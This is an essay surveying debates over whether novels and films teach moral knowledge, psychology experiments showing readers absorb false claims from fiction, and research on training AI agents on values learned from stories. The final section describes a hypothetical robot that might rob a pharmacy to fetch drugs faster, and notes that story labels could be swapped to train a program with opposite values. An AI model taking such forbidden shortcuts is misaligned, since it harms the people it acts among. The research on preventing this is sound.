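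All three of Carroll's arguments seem to apply to this story. It is invented, it contains no argument of its own, and it includes nothing Cephalus couldn't have said earlier if asked. But he still learned something from it, since he had held a definition that conflicted with his own judgment. If philosophers accept that a few lines about a madman can teach people this, Carroll thinks they have no good reason to deny that novels can.

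Socrates' case differs from a novel in that it comes with an argument and is easy to vary. A listener can suppose that the friend is only angry, or that the weapon is a kitchen knife, whereas a novelist settles hundreds of details in advance. Shum warns that readers who imagine a scene vividly do so from someone's point of view, with some features already more noticeable than others, and that they may absorb the author's judgment before they notice how the author has conveyed it. But a case as bare as Socrates' can mislead by what it leaves out. In real life, refusing to return the weapons might provoke the madman, and a novelist has room to follow up such consequences.

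### The wheel in *Howards End*

Carroll's main example is E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End* (1910). Margaret and Helen Schlegel live in London on inherited money and care about books, music and personal relations. The Wilcoxes made their money in West African rubber and are good at getting things done. Carroll reads the Schlegels as standing for imagination and the Wilcoxes for practicality. The characters have these virtues in different ways and to different degrees, and he calls this kind of arrangement a wheel of virtue. Readers compare the characters to work out who has each virtue properly, and so become more aware of the criteria they use to judge real people.

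The comparison is easiest to follow in the case of Leonard Bast, a poor clerk whom the sisters befriend. Henry Wilcox tells them that Bast's employer, an insurance company, is about to fail. They warn Bast, who moves to a worse-paid job and then loses it, while the insurance company turns out to be sound. Henry thinks nobody is to blame. Helen is furious, and brings Bast and his wife, hungry and unannounced, to the wedding of Henry's daughter to demand that he put things right. The sisters' brother Tibby, who is clever and well read, takes little interest in any of it. Margaret sees that they have wronged Bast, but also that a scene at a wedding won't get him a job, so she calms everyone down and asks Henry to give him one.

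A reader might start out believing that an imaginative person is someone who loves art. Tibby is a counterexample, since he loves music and hardly notices other people. She might then decide that imagination is the ability to feel what someone else's life is like. Helen has that ability, but she doesn't picture what her rescue will do to the Basts. So the reader might conclude that the virtue of imagination also includes foreseeing how one's help will affect the people who receive it. This isn't a platitude, and plenty of generous people have failed to learn it. The reader has found out what she herself counts as imagination, so she doesn't need to know whether there was ever a real Helen.

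Carroll thinks works of fiction can also provide counterexamples to rules. He uses *The Third Man* to show that people don't always have a duty to help their friends. Currie and colleagues used the same film to illustrate how banal such lessons are, and almost anyone would agree with this lesson if asked. Still, people say that one must always stand by a friend, and many of them probably mean it until they think of a case like this. Forster wrote in 1938 that he hoped he would have the guts to betray his country rather than his friend. The film makes one wonder how far he would have gone, though it doesn't refute him, because the victims of the friend's adulterated penicillin are sick children, not a country.

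### What a sharper concept leaves out

A person can know exactly what a trait is without knowing whether it is worth having. In Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Onegin kills his friend Lensky in a duel that he considers senseless but fights because he is afraid of what people will say. A reader can gain a precise concept of honour as Russian gentlemen understood it, including who could challenge whom and how a man lost face. If she then decides that honour of this kind is a vice, she needs more than the concept to reach that judgment.

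A defender of Carroll could answer that words such as "generous" and "brave" already express approval, so anyone who learns what generosity is learns something about what is good. But the reader must still decide whether the behaviour in the novel deserves the word. Two readers of *Howards End* may agree about how imaginative and practical each character is but disagree about who is the best person. One admires Margaret, while the other thinks that she forgives Henry too easily and that only Helen, for all the damage she does, takes Bast's ruin seriously. Forster evidently preferred Margaret, but his preference isn't evidence that she is the best person.

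A clear concept of a virtue also doesn't show that anyone has it. Berger and Alfano (2016), in *Virtue, Situationism, and the Cognitive Value of Art*, make this point with results from social psychology. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to give a talk on careers for seminarians or on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped on the ground. Of those who had time to spare, 63 per cent stopped to help, but only 10 per cent of those in a hurry did. Whether a student was about to talk about the Samaritan made no detectable difference. If small pressures have such large effects, people may not have the steady compassion or courage that characters in stories have.

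This was a single experiment with about forty students. Berger and Alfano also report that measures of personality correlate with behaviour at about 0.30 at most, while features of the situation sometimes reach 0.40. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so personality accounts for at most about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and the situation sometimes accounts for 16 per cent. Both shares are small, and they hardly show that character is a myth. Berger and Alfano themselves say that psychologists now give roughly equal weight to character and situation.

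Carroll replied to this line of criticism in 2013, suggesting that fictional characters give people norms for judging themselves and others, whether or not anyone lives up to them. Readers can learn from Odysseus what ideal cunning would be even if nobody is that cunning. This reply protects the claim about concepts by giving up any claim about how people behave. Berger and Alfano doubt that an impossible standard is useful. Readers might give up on courage because they could never match Odysseus. Someone who wrongly believes he has mastered fidelity may walk into temptations that a more modest man would avoid.

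They prefer to value fiction for portraying how character and circumstances combine. In Austen's *Persuasion*, the vain Sir Walter Elliot is on his best behaviour after hearing that an admiral expects to meet a model of good breeding. In Richard Wright's *Native Son*, Bigger Thomas, a poor young black man in Chicago, becomes violent in a society that expects violence from him. These are good examples, but they concern causes and effects. Readers can't tell just by thinking about the concept of good manners whether people behave better when others expect them to. Psychologists have to find that out, so readers again need outside evidence.

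### Adjusting principles and cases

When viewers of *The Third Man* reject the rule that one should always help friends, they rely on a judgment that helping this friend would be wrong. Someone may reasonably ask why that judgment should count for more than the rule. Baccarini answers by combining Carroll's view with wide reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls made famous.

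A person who uses this method tries to make three kinds of belief fit together: judgments about particular cases, general moral principles, and background beliefs, for example about psychology or about how reliable moral judgments are. When two beliefs conflict, she changes or gives up the one she is less sure of, whichever kind it is, until the whole set is coherent. A novel can contribute cases to think about, reveal a conflict she hadn't noticed, or help her understand how far a principle extends.

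Baccarini's example is Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*. The moneylender Shylock has a contract that entitles him to a pound of flesh from Antonio, who can't repay a loan. Many people believe, as Cephalus did, that everyone should get what is due to them, but most of them recoil when Shylock demands exactly that. They also believe that people should not be quick to judge one another. Baccarini thinks the play helps audiences see how to limit the first principle so that it fits with the second.

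The same play shows how much depends on what the audience already believes. The court spares Shylock's life on the condition that he become a Christian. Many in Shakespeare's audience probably thought this merciful, since they believed that conversion would save his soul. Most modern audiences find it cruel. If both groups adjust their principles to fit their judgments about the scene, they will end up with different principles about mercy. The method also requires them to examine their background beliefs, so an Elizabethan who came to doubt that forced baptism saves anyone would have reason to reconsider, but nothing in the play gives him grounds for that doubt.

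Baccarini wants such changes to be gradual. The philosopher Michael DePaul had argued that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and that people also need formative experiences, including experiences of art, which may change their whole moral outlook. Christopher Cowley describes a vegetarian who has run out of arguments and takes a meat-eater to a slaughterhouse, hoping that she will see the meat at her butcher's differently. Baccarini replies that the meat-eater already knew that the meat came from animals that can suffer, and already disapproved of inflicting pain on harmless creatures, but had not connected the two beliefs. The visit makes them vivid enough for her to draw the conclusion. On this view, a powerful novel does much the same for its readers.

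Formative experiences can also corrupt people. Cowley's other example is a humane doctor who goes to work among ethnic minorities, becomes disappointed with his patients and begins to think like a racist. Baccarini thinks the doctor should check this new attitude against everything else he knows, such as statistics about how people in other communities behave, the social causes of his patients' difficulties, and whether his pride is hurt because nobody thanked him. Baccarini thinks people should check the attitudes that art encourages in the same way. Leni Riefenstahl's *Triumph of the Will* makes Nazism look magnificent, while Charlie Chaplin's *The Great Dictator* makes it look ridiculous and vicious. Viewers can decide between them because they know what the Nazis did.

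That is sensible advice, but the facts about Nazism confirm it, not Chaplin's film. Baccarini answers that viewers who already know the facts can still use the film to understand them better. The film may help them see, for instance, why people enjoy belonging to a powerful community that despises others.

The method is least helpful to the people who most need to change. Baccarini objects to DePaul that a Nazi whose beliefs already fit together has no reason, by his own standards, to risk an experience that might change them. Gradual adjustment may not work much better. This man will check *The Great Dictator* against what he thinks he knows and find it full of lies. If he listened to historians, they could correct some of his false factual beliefs, such as his belief in a Jewish conspiracy, and the film might then have some effect on him.

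Shum, who also accepts reflective equilibrium, adds that moral intuitions can come from a prejudiced upbringing, religious indoctrination or unconscious self-interest. Peter Singer concludes that people should leave intuitions out of moral argument. Shum thinks this goes too far, because philosophers use intuitions whenever they refute a theory with a counterexample, as Socrates did with the weapons. Shum would give intuitions some weight but not final authority.

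Shum compares literature with an old pair of glasses. A short-sighted man who needs −5 dioptre lenses breaks his glasses in a busy street and finds an old −2 pair in his bag. He should wear them because he will see a little better, but he should trust what he sees only as far as lenses of that strength justify. Similarly, a novel may be a reader's best means of thinking about a terrorist attack or a parent's dementia without being a good one. On Shum's view, literature contributes to moral reflection and provides partial justification, but strictly speaking it doesn't teach moral knowledge. This reply answers the charge of banality, since people rarely know all the conflicts among their own beliefs, but it only partly meets the demand for warrant.

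### Arguments drawn out of the audience

By 2011 Carroll was making a stronger claim. Harold reports that Carroll, in an essay on Billy Wilder's film *Sunset Boulevard*, argued that some narratives do offer arguments for their theses. Carroll called these arguments maieutic, from the Greek word for midwifery, because the storyteller draws the premises out of the audience's memories and intuitions. This directly answers the complaint that works of fiction don't argue.

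In the film, Norma Desmond, a forgotten star of silent pictures, lives in a decaying mansion and plans her return to the screen. Her butler writes the fan letters that she believes still come from her public. Suppose the thesis is that people deceive themselves about growing old and that those who love them often help them do it. Norma is not evidence for this, because she is fictional and mentally unstable. But a viewer may remember avoiding a mirror, or an uncle whose family encouraged him to keep applying for jobs he could no longer do. The film brings these memories together and arranges them so that they support the thesis. The viewer could later write down the argument using her uncle as evidence, without mentioning Norma.

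In the *Theaetetus*, Plato's Socrates compares himself to a midwife and says that the most important part of his art is testing whether a young man's idea is sound or a phantom. He does this in the *Meno* with an enslaved boy who thinks that doubling the side of a square will double its area. Socrates draws the larger square, and the boy can count that it is four times as big. Wilder's audience has no such diagram to check its ideas against. A film that reminds viewers of their deluded relatives will not remind them of the many who grew old without fuss, and viewers may not notice the omission. Elizabeth Bennet's memories of Darcy similarly seemed to support her mistaken conclusion about him.

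So Carroll can say that an argument takes place, but he still has to show that the argument is good. It may be good when the thesis is about how some people behave, or when the premises are judgments about right and wrong that the viewer would keep after reflection. It is weaker when the thesis is about how most people behave.

### Who does the work

Gibson objects that Kivy's reply leaves too much to the reader. Gibson's textual constraint requires the lesson to be in the work, and he thinks that when readers turn a theme into a hypothesis and check it against their own lives, they supply both the lesson and the evidence. He makes the same objection to Berys Gaut, who argues that people discover truths by applying a fictional world to the real one. After reading George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, for example, they may recognise real people who resemble Casaubon, the elderly scholar who wastes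 his life on a book he will never finish. Gibson agrees that this can be valuable, but he argues that if the truth appears only once readers have applied the character to people they know, the work itself didn't express it. He doesn't make this objection to Carroll, whose earlier work he admires for tying the insight to the way an artwork handles its content.

Read strictly, the constraint seems to rule out too much. When a geometry textbook leaves a proof as an exercise, the student finds a proof that isn't printed in the book. It would still be odd to say that she didn't learn it from the book, because the author chose the exercise and put it after the theorems she needed. Forster likewise put Tibby next to Helen, so a reader who compares them is doing what he arranged for her to do. By contrast, nothing in *Middlemarch* directs a reader to think about her own head of department. The constraint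 is therefore a serious problem for Kivy and Gaut, whose readers do most of their thinking away from the page, and much less of one for Carroll's reading of *Howards End*. The argument from *Sunset Boulevard* falls between these cases, since Wilder supplied its structure but left the viewer to supply its premises.

The constraint also doesn't show that a reader's new belief lacks support. If she has tested it properly, it may be knowledge, whether the credit belongs to her or to the work. Gibson is asking what makes the work valuable, so his point doesn't support the anti-cognitivist claim that no one learns moral truths with the help of novels.

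### Acknowledging what one knows

Gibson's own answer starts with an example of a street accident. A bus runs a red light and hits a crowd. The man beside you takes out his phone, apparently to call for help, but instead rings a friend to tell him about the amazing thing he just saw. In a second version, the man says sincerely that someone should call an ambulance, then walks away with his phone in his pocket. When you look at him in disgust, he is simply puzzled.

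This man knows the facts as well as you do. He would agree that people are hurt and need an ambulance. Gibson thinks the man still fails to understand something, and explains this by distinguishing two kinds of understanding. The man has criterial understanding, which is the ability to tell what counts as an instance of something, such as an injury. He lacks axiological understanding, which is a grasp of how the thing matters and what response it calls for. Following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, Gibson calls such a response acknowledgment, as opposed to mere knowledge.

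Gibson argues that literature is especially good at this. A novelist presents suffering or jealousy as something that happens to particular people, and responds to it through the way the story is told. Because that response is part of the work, so is the insight, which therefore satisfies the textual constraint. Gibson takes from Carroll the idea that literature acts on what people already know, so he can accept the charge of banality. King David, in Sidney's example, had the knowledge but lacked the acknowledgment. Gibson also accepts that literary works neither state truths about the world nor support them with evidence. He disputes none of the objection's three claims, but denies that they make literature cognitively worthless.

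Gibson's main literary example goes beyond these limits. In James Baldwin's story "Going to Meet the Man" (1965), a white deputy sheriff lies awake, unable to have sex with his wife, and remembers his parents taking him as a child to watch a lynching. The memory arouses him. Gibson says that readers already knew what racism is, and that Baldwin prompts them to acknowledge something about it, for instance that it may come from more than hatred and ignorance and may extend to people's sexual natures. But this is a claim about the causes of racism, and it isn't banal. Many people would deny it, and anyone who wants to know whether it is true beyond this fictional character will want evidence. Gibson says that we may in some sense already know it and repress it. He may be right, but people have said the same about many theories of the unconscious that turned out to be wrong.

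In 1978, long before Gibson wrote, Peter Lamarque made a remark that applies to views like Gibson's. Discussing Iris Murdoch's novel *The Black Prince*, he contrasted a proposition, which tells people how things are, with a literary work, which offers them a way to view things. Harold quotes his comment that it is "largely a terminological matter" whether to call the second of these truth. Gibson would probably not object, since he too says that the insight he has in mind isn't truth in the proper sense. Lamarque and Gibson disagree less about what happens when people read Baldwin than about whether to call it a cognitive achievement.

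The dispute is about more than terminology, however, because ways of viewing things can be better or worse. D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) also contains a lynching, and Griffith also responds to it dramatically, by treating the killers as heroes. Audiences who cheered took up an attitude towards something they already knew about. Gibson needs to be able to say that Baldwin's response to lynching is right and Griffith's is not. That is easy to say, since Griffith's picture of black men as a danger to white women was false and lynching is murder. But both are ordinary truths, one historical and one moral, and someone who doubted them would not find support for them in either work.

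## The 1990s to 2020: what readers come to believe from fiction

The audiences who cheered *The Birth of a Nation* may have already held their beliefs about black men, or they may have picked some up from the film. From about 1990, psychologists studied questions like this by putting false claims into stories and then asking readers what they believed. Readers learned falsehoods as well as truths from fiction, and did so very easily. After that it was hard to deny that fiction can teach, and the harder question was how often it teaches something true.

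### False claims in stories

In 1997 Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis gave students stories in which the characters made weak, unsupported claims about the world. Some were blatantly false, such as that mental illness is contagious or that aerobic exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Some students read a story set at their own university, and others read one set at another university. Only those who read about the other university became more inclined to accept the claims.

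The three psychologists thought that people believe what they read unless they make an effort not to, and that a familiar setting prompts this effort, which would make readers careful with novels about places they know. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (Wheeler, Green and Brock, 1999) reports three exact repetitions of the experiments. The students consistently became readier to accept what the characters had said, but the setting no longer made the difference it had made before.

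Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, first checked that students already knew the sixteen claims they would test, such as that seat belts save lives. A separate group of students picked the true version of each claim over a false one about 92 per cent of the time. Then 28 other students read a 19-page story, adapted from one that Prentice and colleagues had used, with half the claims in their true form and half in their false form. After seven and a half minutes of puzzles, they judged whether statements were true in everyday life. They made twice as many mistakes about the claims they had read in the false form as about those they had read in the true form.

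Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read stories that mentioned general knowledge facts. Houts (2021), in *Facts from Fiction*, illustrates their method with a character who mentions sailing across the Pacific, the largest ocean. In a misleading version the character names the Atlantic instead, and in a neutral version no ocean at all. After an unrelated task, the readers took a general knowledge test. Across three experiments, the accurate versions helped people answer correctly and the misleading ones led them to give the wrong answer, whether the fact was obscure or well known. The effect grew if people read the stories more than once.

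These experiments measure how readily people believe stories, not how often stories are wrong. Rapp and colleagues deliberately falsified half their claims. Novelists usually get the capital of Russia right because they have no reason to get it wrong, so the geography readers learn from novels will mostly be true. If warrant comes from a reliable process, some of those beliefs may well be knowledge. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how often fiction's moral lessons are true, and novelists have far more reason to change human nature to suit a plot than to change geography.

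### Knowing that it is fiction

Readers in these experiments had no reason to mistake the stories for news, so they presumably took what Lamarque and Olsen call the fictive stance, imagining what they read without taking any of it as asserted. They still came away with new beliefs about the world.

In 2000, Green and Brock published four experiments, each with between 69 and 274 participants, on what they called transportation, the experience of being absorbed in a story. In their best-known story, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Green and Brock also tested whether labelling a story as fact or fiction made a difference, and it generally didn't. The belief about patients is partly moral, so this experiment is closer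 than a quiz about oceans to the lessons that philosophers argue about.

However, Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, concluded that readers only partly merge what they read in fiction with their other knowledge. In one experiment, invented facts affected people's judgments about the real world. In a second, what people remembered from the story stayed partly separate from their other knowledge.

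*Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that keeping track of sources cannot fully explain how people handle fact and fiction. The participants in the study by Marsh and colleagues knowingly used the stories to answer the questions, so they had not simply forgotten where they read the information.

These experiments don't contradict the claim that fiction asserts nothing, because that claim is about what an author vouches for and the experiments are about what readers believe. But an anti-cognitivist can no longer use that claim to argue that readers learn nothing from a novel. The results are also a problem for Sidney, since his poet can leave people with false beliefs without ever lying. For example, a reader who comes to fear psychiatric patients after reading about a fictional murder has nobody to ask for a correction, because the author asserted nothing.

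### Warnings and corrections

*Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) reports three experiments on how to make readers less trusting of stories. In the first, warning students that the stories contained errors made no difference. In the second, the researchers warned everyone and gave some of them stories written for twelve-year-olds, because easier reading might leave more attention for spotting mistakes. That didn't help either. In the third, students had to press a key whenever they noticed an error. They then repeated fewer errors on the test, but still some. According to Dreyer (2013), who summarised the work on the blog OnFiction, readers repeated 5 per cent of the errors they had noticed.

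Rapp and colleagues list other remedies that failed, including slower presentation, rereading and pointing out possible errors. Some of these made people rely on the errors more. Rapp and colleagues instead had readers correct the mistakes as they read, which substantially reduced wrong answers.

They favour an explanation based on memory. Someone who reads that the capital of Kentucky is Louisville forms a new memory linking the two names. When a question about Kentucky comes up later, that memory may come to mind before the older, correct memory that the capital is Frankfort. A reader who stops to write "Frankfort" uses the older memory and so strengthens it.

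This remedy works only for readers who already know the answer. A reader who knows that seat belts save lives can correct a character who denies it, but she has no such knowledge to draw on when a novel suggests something about marriage or grief that she has never considered. This is a problem for Kivy, who expected readers to test a novel's hypotheses between sittings. Readers can do this, but the experiments suggest that they rarely do so unprompted, and they are least able to when the hypothesis is new to them.

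Vidmar hoped that readers would judge a novelist as they judge any informant. Houts tested something close to this with shortened versions of the stories that Marsh and colleagues had used. In some versions the narrator began with two absurd claims, such as that the Pilgrims sailed to America on the *Titanic*, and in others with two true ones. Houts expected readers to be more wary of a third claim if the first two were absurd. But the absurd claims gave readers little protection when the third claim was false. They made a clear difference only when it was true, and readers then learned less from it than they did when the first two claims were also true.

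### Missing the moral

In most of these experiments, a character states the claim outright. The moral of a story is usually harder to find, and children often miss it. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*, a review of research on picture books, describes a 1999 study by Darcia Narvaez and colleagues. They found that even third graders, aged about eight or nine, have trouble saying what a story's moral theme is. The children often chose answers that shared some superficial feature with the story but not its theme. Similarly, a child who has heard how the tortoise beat the hare might match the story with another about a race rather than one about a slow, patient pupil who does well in an exam.

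The moral of a fable can be hard for children to work out. *Children's understanding of Aesop's fables* points out that the wicked character often wins. In one fable, a fox flatters a crow into singing and eats the cheese the crow drops. Adults take this as a warning against vanity, but a child could reasonably conclude that flattery works. In *Narrative discourse comprehension in Greek-speaking children with autism spectrum disorder*, an older group of children was significantly better at giving the morals of two fables than either autistic children or non-autistic children with similar language skills.

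These results count against a common argument for giving children stories meant to improve them morally. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* describes the theory behind this argument, which is that the moral truth is in the text and the child only has to absorb it. The results also weaken the reply that a lesson too obvious to interest an adult may be new to a child, because the child is less likely to get it from the story. Many simple stories may therefore convey their moral mainly to people who already know it. A parent can help by stating the moral, but then the child has the parent's word for it as well as the story.

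### Harold's three dangers

Harold describes three ways in which literature can make readers' beliefs worse. The first is by giving them false information. Here he relies on Gerrig's conclusion that readers believe fiction by default and resist it only when something makes them look closely. He adds that a reader can reject a claim and still be affected by it. Because she has practised imagining that it is true, she may later find similar claims more credible and notice evidence for them. For example, a swimmer who knows that *Jaws* is nonsense may still remember every report of a shark attack.

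The second danger is false confidence. Harold worries that a white reader who thinks Styron's novel has shown him what slavery was like may support harmful policies. Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* (1906), about Chicago's meatpacking workers, raises the same problem even though Sinclair did careful research. The novel may give readers an accurate sense of what the workers' jobs were like, but they have to learn about the research from somewhere else, and a careless novelist could have made them feel just as well informed.

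Marsh and colleagues also found that people who had read a fact in a story were more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with wrong answers that hardly anyone gave without having read the story, so most of these readers can't have known the "facts" beforehand. Stolnitz's charge of banality depends on readers recognising the lessons of art as things they already knew, and some of that recognition may be an illusion produced by reading. The illusion can't explain all of it, since people know without reading novels that summer is warm and that pride causes trouble. Still, a reader's feeling of having already known a lesson is weaker evidence of prior knowledge than it seems.

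Harold's third danger is that readers treat real lives and people as if they were in stories. A life has no plot, and most lives don't center on a single conflict that the hero must overcome. Few people consciously believe that their own marriage will go the way of a romance novel, but the novels may still affect what they expect from it and how disappointed they are. Fictional people also tend to have steadier characters than real ones. Berger and Alfano quote the philosopher Adam Morton, who thinks that fiction can make an impossible personality seem possible and can make a motive seem a likely cause of an action that it seldom causes.

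This last danger is the least well documented of the three. It would take a long study to show that novels, rather than gossip or wishful thinking, give people such ideas. Harold says all three dangers are compatible with literary cognitivism, because the same book can leave a reader better informed about some things and worse informed about others.

### An author chooses the ending

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave a general reason for distrusting stories. He complained that people who discuss advanced AI keep bringing up the *Terminator* films. He said they know the films are fiction but reason from them as if the events had happened.

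Yudkowsky's main point is that storytellers can't express uncertainty as forecasters do. A forecaster can give three outcomes chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A novelist has to pick one, and she picks it because it makes a good story. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who remarked that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. Such an ending may be much more probable than one in which human heroes defeat an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

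Reading more stories doesn't solve this. All six of Austen's completed novels end with the heroine's marriage, but someone who has read them all has learned nothing about how often women in Elizabeth Bennet's position married well. Historians and journalists also select their material, and people who follow crime news may overestimate how common crime is. But historians select from real events, so each case at least shows that such a thing can happen.

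The argument applies to lessons about what usually happens or is likely to happen, but not to counterexamples such as Socrates' madman, where one possible case is enough to refute a general claim.

### Currie's doubts and Olive's reply

A cognitivist could answer that great novelists choose their endings well because they understand people, but in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) Gregory Currie doubts that novelists have any special expertise about the mind, though critics often praise them for it. The doubt is reasonable because a novelist who writes about jealousy finds out whether readers were convinced, not whether the portrayal was accurate, while a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Readers are not good judges of accuracy if they can half believe that mental illness is contagious. Novelists do learn about jealousy from their own lives, but everyone else does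 too, so this doesn't give them special expertise.

Currie also thinks that pretence is central to fiction. As Colette Olive explains in *More than Metaphor* (Debates in Aesthetics, Vol. 19, No. 1), he holds that this pretence undermines the step from beliefs about the story to beliefs about the world. The experiments show that readers take that step all the time, so his claim is more convincing as a claim about whether they are entitled to take it.

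Olive defends philosophers who say that literature deepens understanding even when it supplies no new truths. Her main opponent is Lamarque, who complained in 1997 that such philosophers rely on metaphors like "illumination" and never say what the reader gains. She answers that psychologists have described some of the processes involved. One is reflection, in which unusual language interrupts readers' habits of thought and gives them a chance to reconsider their beliefs. In a 2007 experiment that Olive cites, Willie van Peer and colleagues gave each reader one of six lines of poetry. Readers of the lines that departed furthest from everyday language agreed more strongly with statements such as "It makes me stop and think".

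Olive reports that Currie, Stacie Friend and colleagues failed to reproduce an earlier finding that fiction makes people less impatient for definite answers. She concludes that broad claims, such as that literature makes people more knowledgeable, will be very hard to establish, and that researchers should defend the narrower claim that literature prompts reflection.

That is a fair answer to Lamarque, since "stopping to think" is not an empty metaphor, but a weaker one to Currie, because people can stop to think and still reach the wrong conclusion. Olive mentions the epistemologist Michael Hannon's point that understanding something also seems to require an accurate picture of it. In another study she cites, people who read Chekhov's story "The Lady with the Little Dog" changed how they rated their own conscientiousness and emotional stability, while people who read about the same events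 in a non-fictional style did not. The story evidently made its readers think about themselves. To find out whether their new ratings were accurate, the researchers would have needed to compare them with something else, such as the opinions of people who knew the readers well.

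## From 2016: stories as a source of norms for machines

Psychologists had shown that people pick up both true and false beliefs from stories. In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed that machines could pick up values from stories too. They argued in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* that programmers can't list everything a machine must not do, so the machine will have to learn what people value.

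Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, wrote that in a perfect world humanity would come with a user manual for a computer to scan. Since it doesn't, he suggested using the fiction of different societies, because its heroes tend to act on their culture's values. One of his examples is the tale of George Washington confessing to having chopped down a cherry tree. Although Washington almost certainly never did this, the tale is still evidence that people who pass it on to their children value honesty, but not that they are right to value it.

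### Points for an ordinary errand

Riedl and Harrison didn't start with novels. Their method had three steps:

1. They asked many people on the internet to write a short, simple story about the same everyday task, such as collecting a prescription.
2. A program called Scheherazade matched up sentences that described the same event in different stories and worked out which events usually came before which. It joined the events into a graph, with branches where people did the task differently.
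3. A second program, Quixote, turned the graph into rewards, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* describes as points for each decision. An agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, then practised the task in simulation and learned by trial and error to collect as many points as it could.

The World Economic Forum (2016) describes the test case for Quixote. A robot has to bring drugs home from a pharmacy. If that is its only goal, it might rob the pharmacy, because queuing and paying just take up time. Quixote gives the robot points for queuing and paying, because the people who wrote the stories queued and paid.

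Riedl told the radio programme Science Friday that the stories were "really kind of procedures". He avoided better stories because storytellers leave out whatever they expect their audience to know. A news report about a bank robbery, for example, covers only what made that robbery unusual, so a program that read many such reports would never learn what all bank robberies have in common. Stolnitz complained that the lessons of literature are banal, but Riedl needed stories more banal than published ones. Novelists seldom mention that a character paid for her medicine, so he had to ask people to write dull stories that included such details.

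An agent trained in this way doesn't learn that robbery is wrong. It gets no points for robbing the pharmacy because nobody mentioned robbery when describing an ordinary errand, and it would also get none for singing to the pharmacist, which is harmless. Real fiction would cause worse trouble, since an agent that earned points for acting like the hero of *Crime and Punishment* would murder a pawnbroker. To avoid this, it would have to understand that Dostoevsky presents the murder as a crime. Riedl accepted that computers would probably need to understand stories as well as people do before they could learn values from them.

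Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, doubted that stories contain enough detail to teach something like driving. They proposed using records of human behavior instead. Their agent loses points for doing what people almost never do and gains points for doing what people nearly always do. The method assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time. In one simulation, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk, with 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. With the extra points, the robot learned to step around the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones.

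But Wu and Lin had no records of real people in such a room. They generated the "human" data with a program that followed these two rules 95 per cent of the time. The simulation shows that an agent can learn norms from examples of behaviour, but it is no evidence that common behaviour is ethical, because Wu and Lin had built the ethical rules into the data.

### Goofus, Gallant and the label

Riedl and Harrison's group next tried stories not written for computers. *Goofus & Gallant* is a comic strip that has appeared in an American children's magazine since the 1940s. Gallant behaves properly and Goofus behaves badly in the same everyday situations. For *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from the strip and replaced the names with pronouns. They labelled everything Gallant did as good and everything Goofus did as bad, then trained several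 programs on half the sentences and tested them on the rest.

BERT, a Google language model pretrained on Wikipedia and a large collection of self-published books, was the most accurate. It classified 61.4 per cent of the test sentences correctly before any training on the strip and 90.8 per cent afterwards. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the strip 81.8 per cent of the time. BERT had been trained on almost 700 of the strip's own verdicts, while the people relied on their own sense of what is normal, so its higher score doesn't mean that it had better moral judgment.

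Those verdicts came from the labels. A child who reads the strip soon learns that Gallant is the one to copy. The researchers gave BERT neither the names nor the pictures, only sentences about what somebody did, each with a label they had attached because they knew how the strip works. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that someone could swap the labels and train a program with the opposite values. The sentences helped BERT to recognise the kind of conduct that goes with each label, and so to classify new cases, but the same sentences would have helped just as much with the labels swapped.

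Frazier and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to other stories. They used *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers. In one plot a man forges a friend's name to escape his debts, and in another a man tries to prove a friend innocent of a crime. BERT, with no further training, classified 74.1 per cent of the plots correctly. Judging by their other figures, about three quarters of the plots had the same label, so a program that always chose that label would have done as well. BERT had still learned something, because when it chose the rarer label it was right about half the time, twice as often as chance would predict. On plot summaries from science fiction, BERT was right 65 per cent of the time and a similar model 73 per cent.

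Paid participants labeled these plots by considering whether an act would be surprising in its context. This is a doubtful measure of right and wrong, because nobody is surprised when the villain of a space opera opens fire on his enemies, and an act of great generosity can be very surprising.

The researchers' own values also affected which stories they used. They left out strips from before 1995 because social conventions had changed, and they removed *Plotto*'s overtly racist and misogynistic plots, which reduced the collection from 1,462 to 900. Both decisions were sensible, but the researchers could not have learned from either the strip or the handbook which of its norms were out of date or wrong. Riedl, a co-author, had argued on Science Friday against cherry-picking stories because people who do so may unintentionally reinforce behaviour.

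### Naming the principle

A program that can only label behavior "good" or "bad" can't explain why what Goofus did was wrong. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to train a program to name the principle at stake in each panel. Crowdworkers described the principles in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories, such as politeness, caution and cooperation.

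Their best program put the right category first 32 per cent of the time. People did so 14 per cent of the time, but the comparison is unfair to them. The program had trained on 617 panels that the researchers had already sorted, and for each new panel it received a signal showing whether the character was upholding the principle or violating it. The tests also differed. People judged 13 panels, one for each category, while the program judged 155, more than a sixth of which were about friendliness.

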